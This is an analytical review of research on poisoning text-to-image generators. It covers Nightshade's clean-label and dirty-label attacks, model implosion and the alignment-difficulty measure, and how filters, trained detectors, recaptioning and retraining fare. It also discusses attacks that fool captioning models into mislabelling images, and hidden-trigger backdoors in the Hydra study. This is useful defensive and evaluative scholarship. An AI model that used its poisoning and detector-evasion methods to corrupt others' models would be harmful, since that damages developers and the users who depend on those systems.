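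Ding and colleagues attribute that gap to the lower AD of clean-label data. The same reasoning is hard to reconcile with Conjecture 4.1, the claim that a model can learn poisoned data as well as clean data if the poison hardly changes AD. A single attack raised AD by only about 0.003 and 100 clean-label attacks by only 0.005, yet the 100 attacks cut utility from 0.884 to 0.663.

The likely cause is that AD uses CLIP distances, which barely change when an image is altered to target the generator's own encoder. Consistent with this, the published figures imply an average distance of about 0.60 for a clean-label pair, much closer to the 0.51 for a clean pair than to the 0.98 for a dirty-label pair. AD therefore leaves out much of the mismatch that the generator trains on. Replacing CLIP would not be straightforward, because the generator's VAE encodes only images and cannot measure the distance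 between an image and a caption.

CLIP also scores the output, and it makes mistakes there too. At 100 poisoned concepts, 85% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed the prompt-match test, but only 18% passed both that and the aesthetic test. At least two-thirds therefore passed for prompt match but failed the aesthetic test. Many of the model's pictures were blocks of colour. Ding and colleagues prefer model utility to prompt match alone because they know that CLIP can pass an empty picture. They describe such pictures as outliers, but these may be common in this model.

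### Does the number of concepts matter?

Two further tests use image classifiers, rather than CLIP scores, to check whether each generated picture shows the right class. One uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ding and colleagues trained a clean model on all of it, then fine-tuned the model on 50 pairs from each of 100 classes. In a poisoned class, all 50 pairs were wrong. The other test uses CIFAR10, which has 50,000 tiny images in ten classes. For this test, they trained models from scratch and added 3,000 mislabelled pairs to the 5,000 correct ones in each poisoned class.

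| Dataset | Poisoned classes | Poison share | Feature AD | Accuracy, unpoisoned classes | Accuracy, poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0 | 0% | 0.411 | 0.735 | – |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10% | 0.465 | 0.724 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 50% | 0.679 | 0.567 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 100% | 0.935 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.964 | – |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 10.7% | 0.107 | 0.620 | 0.803 |
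| CIFAR10 | 4 | 19.4% | 0.194 | 0.679 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 26.5% | 0.265 | 0.680 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 32.4% | 0.324 | 0.874 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 37.5% | 0.375 | – | 0.434 |

The ImageNet model imploded when the researchers poisoned more than 50 classes. But with 100 poisoned classes, every pair in the fine-tuning set was wrong, and the set included none of the 900 unpoisoned classes. The drop to 0.190 therefore shows the effect of training only on wrong pairs, which is very different from training on a few bad samples among many good ones.

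In the row for ten ImageNet classes, a 10% poison share lowered accuracy on the unpoisoned classes by only about one percentage point. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an 8% share of dirty-label poison across 100 concepts lowered scores on unpoisoned concepts by 24 points. The models, data and scoring all differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if spreading poison over more concepts does more harm.

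The CIFAR10 results suggest the same thing, though less reliably. Feature AD for CIFAR10 equals the poison share, because the researchers set the distance to 0 for a correct pair and 1 for a wrong one. At a poison share of 32%, accuracy on the unpoisoned classes was still 0.874. Ding and colleagues conclude that CIFAR10 models do not implode, probably because ten simple classes are easy to learn even with false pairings.

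However, the row containing 0.874 is inconsistent. Eight poisoned classes at 0.414 and two unpoisoned classes at 0.874 average 0.506, but the paper gives an overall accuracy of 0.452. If the overall figure and the one for poisoned classes are right, the unpoisoned classes scored about 0.60. Poisoning two classes also cut accuracy on the other eight from 0.964 to 0.620, lower than the accuracy of the two poisoned classes. Unpoisoned classes were therefore damaged even when there were few classes, although the damage did not clearly grow as the researchers added more poison.

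The model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch provides better evidence that breadth matters. 500 attacks seriously harmed it, although the poison made up less than 5% of the training data. A small share of poison can evidently be enough when it covers many concepts.

Yet mismatched captions spread across many concepts do not always harm a model. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues trained latent diffusion models from scratch on captioned web images, after corrupting between 2.5% and 20% of the data by swapping captions between randomly chosen pairs. With up to 7.5% corruption, the models produced better and more varied pictures than models trained on clean captions. With more corruption, most measures got worse again. Random swaps should raise feature AD about as much as the same share of dirty-label poison does,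 but the model that Ding and colleagues trained from scratch with 8% poisoned data lost more than a quarter of its utility.

The gap may arise because an attack repeats one error many times, while random swaps introduce varied errors. AD does not measure this consistency. Differences in training data and scoring could also account for the gap.

None of these experiments holds the poison share fixed while changing the number of concepts. Researchers could, for example, put 20,000 poisoned samples into a set of 50,000 in three ways: 40 in each of 500 concepts, 200 in each of 100, or 2,000 in each of 10. All three sets would have almost the same AD. If models trained on the three sets were equally damaged, the amount of mislabelled data would be enough to explain implosion, regardless of how many concepts were poisoned. If the model with 500 poisoned concepts did much worse, the number of concepts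 would matter in a way that AD does not capture.

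## Filtering, retraining and whether implosion can be avoided

Ding and colleagues used alignment difficulty to examine three possible defences from the Nightshade paper: removing pairs whose image and caption match badly, removing pairs that cause a high training loss, and retraining a damaged model on clean data. They considered only clean-label poison and found all three defences inadequate. Later detectors do much better against Nightshade because their makers trained them on its output.

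### Filters that score each pair

A caption-match filter gives every pair a CLIP similarity score and discards the lowest-scoring pairs. Because Nightshade's alterations barely affect CLIP scores, poisoned and clean pairs overlap, and a cut-off that removes half the poison also removes 21% of the clean data. The largest clean-label test had 20,000 poisoned samples and 30,000 clean ones. This filter would leave 10,000 poisoned and 23,700 clean samples, reducing the poison share only from 40% to about 30%. Ding and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data, but in their main test, clean-label poison already did serious damage when it made up 20% of the data.

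"Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models" does not measure training loss. It argues that the pairs with the highest loss contribute most to alignment difficulty (AD), and it calculates each pair's contribution instead. The structure part of that contribution has nearly the same distribution for poisoned and clean pairs, and the feature part is again the caption-match score. The paper therefore concludes that a loss filter would also fail.

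Shan and colleagues had measured the loss itself, using a clean pretrained model. Their filter caught 47% of Nightshade samples while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. A random filter with the same false-alarm rate would have caught only 10% of the poison, so measuring loss helps somewhat. But 159 of 300 poisoned samples for a concept remained, and the attack still worked almost as well. The table shows what each filter would do to the set of 20,000 poisoned and 30,000 clean samples if the published rates held there.

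| Filter | Tested by | Poison type | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Poison share left (from 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption match | Ding and colleagues | Clean-label | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Caption match | Shan and colleagues | Clean-label | 47% | 10% | 28% |
| Training loss | Shan and colleagues | Clean-label | 47% | 10% | 28% |
| Unusual gradients | Shan and colleagues | Clean-label | under 32% | 10% | over 33% |
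| Caption match | Shan and colleagues | Dirty-label | 89% | 10% | 8% |

Shan and colleagues also report precision, the fraction of flagged samples that are actually poisoned. It was 73% for the loss filter and 63% for caption matching. The two filters have the same recall and false-alarm rate, so this gap must come from different proportions of poison in their test sets and does not show that loss is the better signal. Precision would be far lower in a web crawl. If 1% of the images were poisoned, these filters would discard about 21 clean images for every poisoned one. Some of those clean images would be unusual examples that a model particularly needs.

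Counting words does not help much either. Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random subsets, each with 500,000 images, from the same web dataset. On average, over 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two subsets. Adding 300 poisoned samples changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%, so an attack would look like ordinary variation.

### Detectors trained on the poison

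Shan and colleagues suggested that a developer might catch more poison by adapting an alignment model to it, but left this to future work. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) also tailored a detector to the poison. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could generate their own poisoned examples and train a network to recognise the pattern the tool adds. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At that detection rate, about four of the 20,000 poisoned samples would remain.

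LightShed also removes the pattern it finds, which undermines another argument for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had reasoned that the poison would protect artists even if developers could detect it, because developers would leave the poisoned images out of training. But a developer who can restore an image has no technical reason to leave it out. In an account published by the University of Cambridge, Foerster likewise warned that artists who use such tools may still find their work in training sets.

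If Nightshade's makers changed the pattern, LightShed would need new examples. But artists cannot recall images they have already published, which keep the old pattern. A developer may not need a specialised detector. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image generators threaten protections of this kind in general.

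### Automatic captions

Many developers now discard the captions they find on the web and generate new ones with a vision-language model, a network that describes images in text. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators and found documentation of the training data for ten. Of those ten, all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 use automatic captions.

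Recaptioning training images with a model defeats dirty-label poison. If an attacker posts a photograph of a chandelier with the caption "bird", the captioning model replaces that caption with one that describes a chandelier. The dirty-label experiments in the implosion paper therefore apply to developers who still rely on captions from the web.

Clean-label poison survives recaptioning because a captioning model identifies the same bird that people see. When Shan and colleagues recaptioned a poisoned dataset with a model called BLIP, Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6%. But Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Nightshade, expect poison made for one model to have little effect on others, because the alteration has to suit the generator's own encoder. They did not test this, and in the Nightshade experiments attacks usually worked on other models too.

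An attacker can target the captioning model instead, for example by altering photographs of statues so that the model describes cats. The developer's own software then creates the dirty-label pair, an image with the wrong caption. In tests, three open captioning models mislabelled between 71% and 93% of the altered images. With 125 mislabelled images per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on the poisoned words at least about 90% of the time. With 25 images per concept, it failed 58% of the time.

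Simple defences stopped the basic version of the attack. Compressing each image as a JPEG before captioning eliminated the mislabelling, and a caption-match filter removed all the poison along with 5% of the clean data. An attacker who anticipated both defences could largely defeat them, raising mislabelling after compression to 89% and reducing the share of poison the filter caught to 6%. A more intensive defence, which uses a diffusion model to clean every image, reduced mislabelling to 1.7%. But it also made the captions of clean images so much less precise that a developer applying the usual quality threshold would discard over a quarter of the data. Cleaning 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card.

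This attack could bring back the kind of poison that raises AD most, but Wu and colleagues poisoned only 25 concepts and did not test for implosion.

### Repairing or replacing a damaged model

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer can try to repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean data. Ding and colleagues tried this on a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that had imploded after clean-label attacks on 500 concepts. The table shows the fraction of pictures that matched the prompt.

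| Clean samples used for repair | All concepts | Unpoisoned concepts | Poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.584 |
| 5,000 | 0.660 | 0.652 | 0.668 |
| 10,000 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| 20,000 | 0.715 | 0.734 | 0.696 |
| 30,000 | 0.733 | 0.718 | 0.748 |
| Model never poisoned | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |

Retraining on 30,000 clean samples closed only half of the gap, although just 20,000 poisoned samples had caused the damage. Most of the gain came from the first 10,000 clean samples. Ding and colleagues had expected slow progress because the network starts retraining with entangled associations.

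A single attack is also hard to remove by retraining. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 samples and then trained it on 200,000 additional clean images, but the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Concept sparsity helps explain this, because a random batch of that size contains only about 80 images of a concept with a 0.04% share. Sparsity explains less about the imploded model, in which unpoisoned words recovered no faster than poisoned ones.

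Training on human preferences may be a better repair. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. Further training with a clean reward model, which scores pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them, steadily weakened the effect of the poison. But they did not try this on an imploded model. They also trained with prompts about jokers, and a developer whose model had hundreds of poisoned words might not know which prompts to include.

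Ding and colleagues advise developers to go back to the last version saved before the attack, and Shan and colleagues had also seen few alternatives. A developer who keeps old versions therefore loses only the update. That loss can still be substantial, because the computing time is wasted and repeating the update with the same data would break the model again. The developer has to find the poison, buy other data or do without. This fits Nightshade's purpose of making unlicensed data more expensive, but it is a much weaker threat than permanent damage.

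Reverting to a clean version is harder in two situations. A developer who trains from scratch on poisoned data may not have one, and Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. Poison may also build up over several updates. Implosion is easy to notice, but the developer may mistake a version that fails on only a few words for a clean one and start the next attempt from it.

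### Many false associations without implosion

*Awakening the Hydra* examines whether a model can absorb many false associations without imploding. In it, Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute implosion to conflicting training signals. They planted 500 false associations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each of which takes effect only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. On prompts without a trigger, human judges found that 96.6% of pictures matched the text, compared with 100% for the clean model, and FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. With Nightshade poison on 500 concepts, the match rate in the same benchmark was 59.1%.

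The number of false associations alone therefore does not cause implosion. This counts against a simple reading of Conjecture 4.3, in which each poisoned concept uses up some of a fixed capacity until none is left. Conflict between associations is a plausible alternative, since "bird" keeps its ordinary meaning in any prompt without the trigger. However, the experiment does not isolate conflict as the cause, because the attackers also controlled the training process and designed it to preserve normal output. People who use Nightshade control only the images they post and do not coordinate their targets, so the result gives no reason to expect a model to keep working after many of their attacks.

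### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a generator from Black Forest Labs, use joint attention instead of separate cross-attention layers. Joint attention puts words and picture regions into one sequence and lets each draw on all the others. AD depends only on the training data, so the theorem applies to these models as much as to older ones, but the evidence from cross-attention maps applies less directly.

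Poisoning a few concepts still works. Duan and colleagues ran Nightshade against Stable Diffusion 3.5 with six goals, such as making pictures of fruit show strawberries. The intended feature appeared in 52% to 94% of the poisoned model's pictures, compared with 0% to 9% of the clean model's. These goals are easier than turning birds into chandeliers, because a strawberry is a fruit. Duan and colleagues say that the poisoned images in this kind of attack "directly contain the target concept", so they may not have used Nightshade's clean-label form.

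Wu and colleagues set harder goals, such as sunflowers for "cow", and made FLUX fail on 99% of pictures for the poisoned words. They fine-tuned FLUX and SDXL on 12,500 pairs, 3,125 (25%) of them poisoned, yet SDXL's pictures for poisoned words often showed the target clearly. In the implosion paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures matched fewer than half of all prompts, poisoned or not, after training with a slightly smaller share of dirty-label poison, 20%, spread over 250 concepts. The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues used more samples per concept and did not report results for unpoisoned words. But it suggests that a model can train on a large share of poison and still draw definite objects if the poison affects only a few words.

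### No known case outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports that a deployed generator has imploded. In each, researchers poisoned their own copies of open models. By June 2025, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects artists' styles, more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). That figure does not show how many poisoned images have reached a training set. An implosion might also not become public, because a company could discard the failed update.

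Accidental implosion is unlikely for the largest models because it would take so many poisoned images. The Nightshade paper's model trained from scratch broke when just under 5% of its training images were poisoned. To reach that share in a dataset of 600 million, artists would need to add about 30 million poisoned images, and the developer would have to miss them. For an update of 100,000 images, the same share is only about 5,000, but neither Chicago paper tested whether so few poisoned images, spread over hundreds of concepts, can make a fine-tuned model implode.
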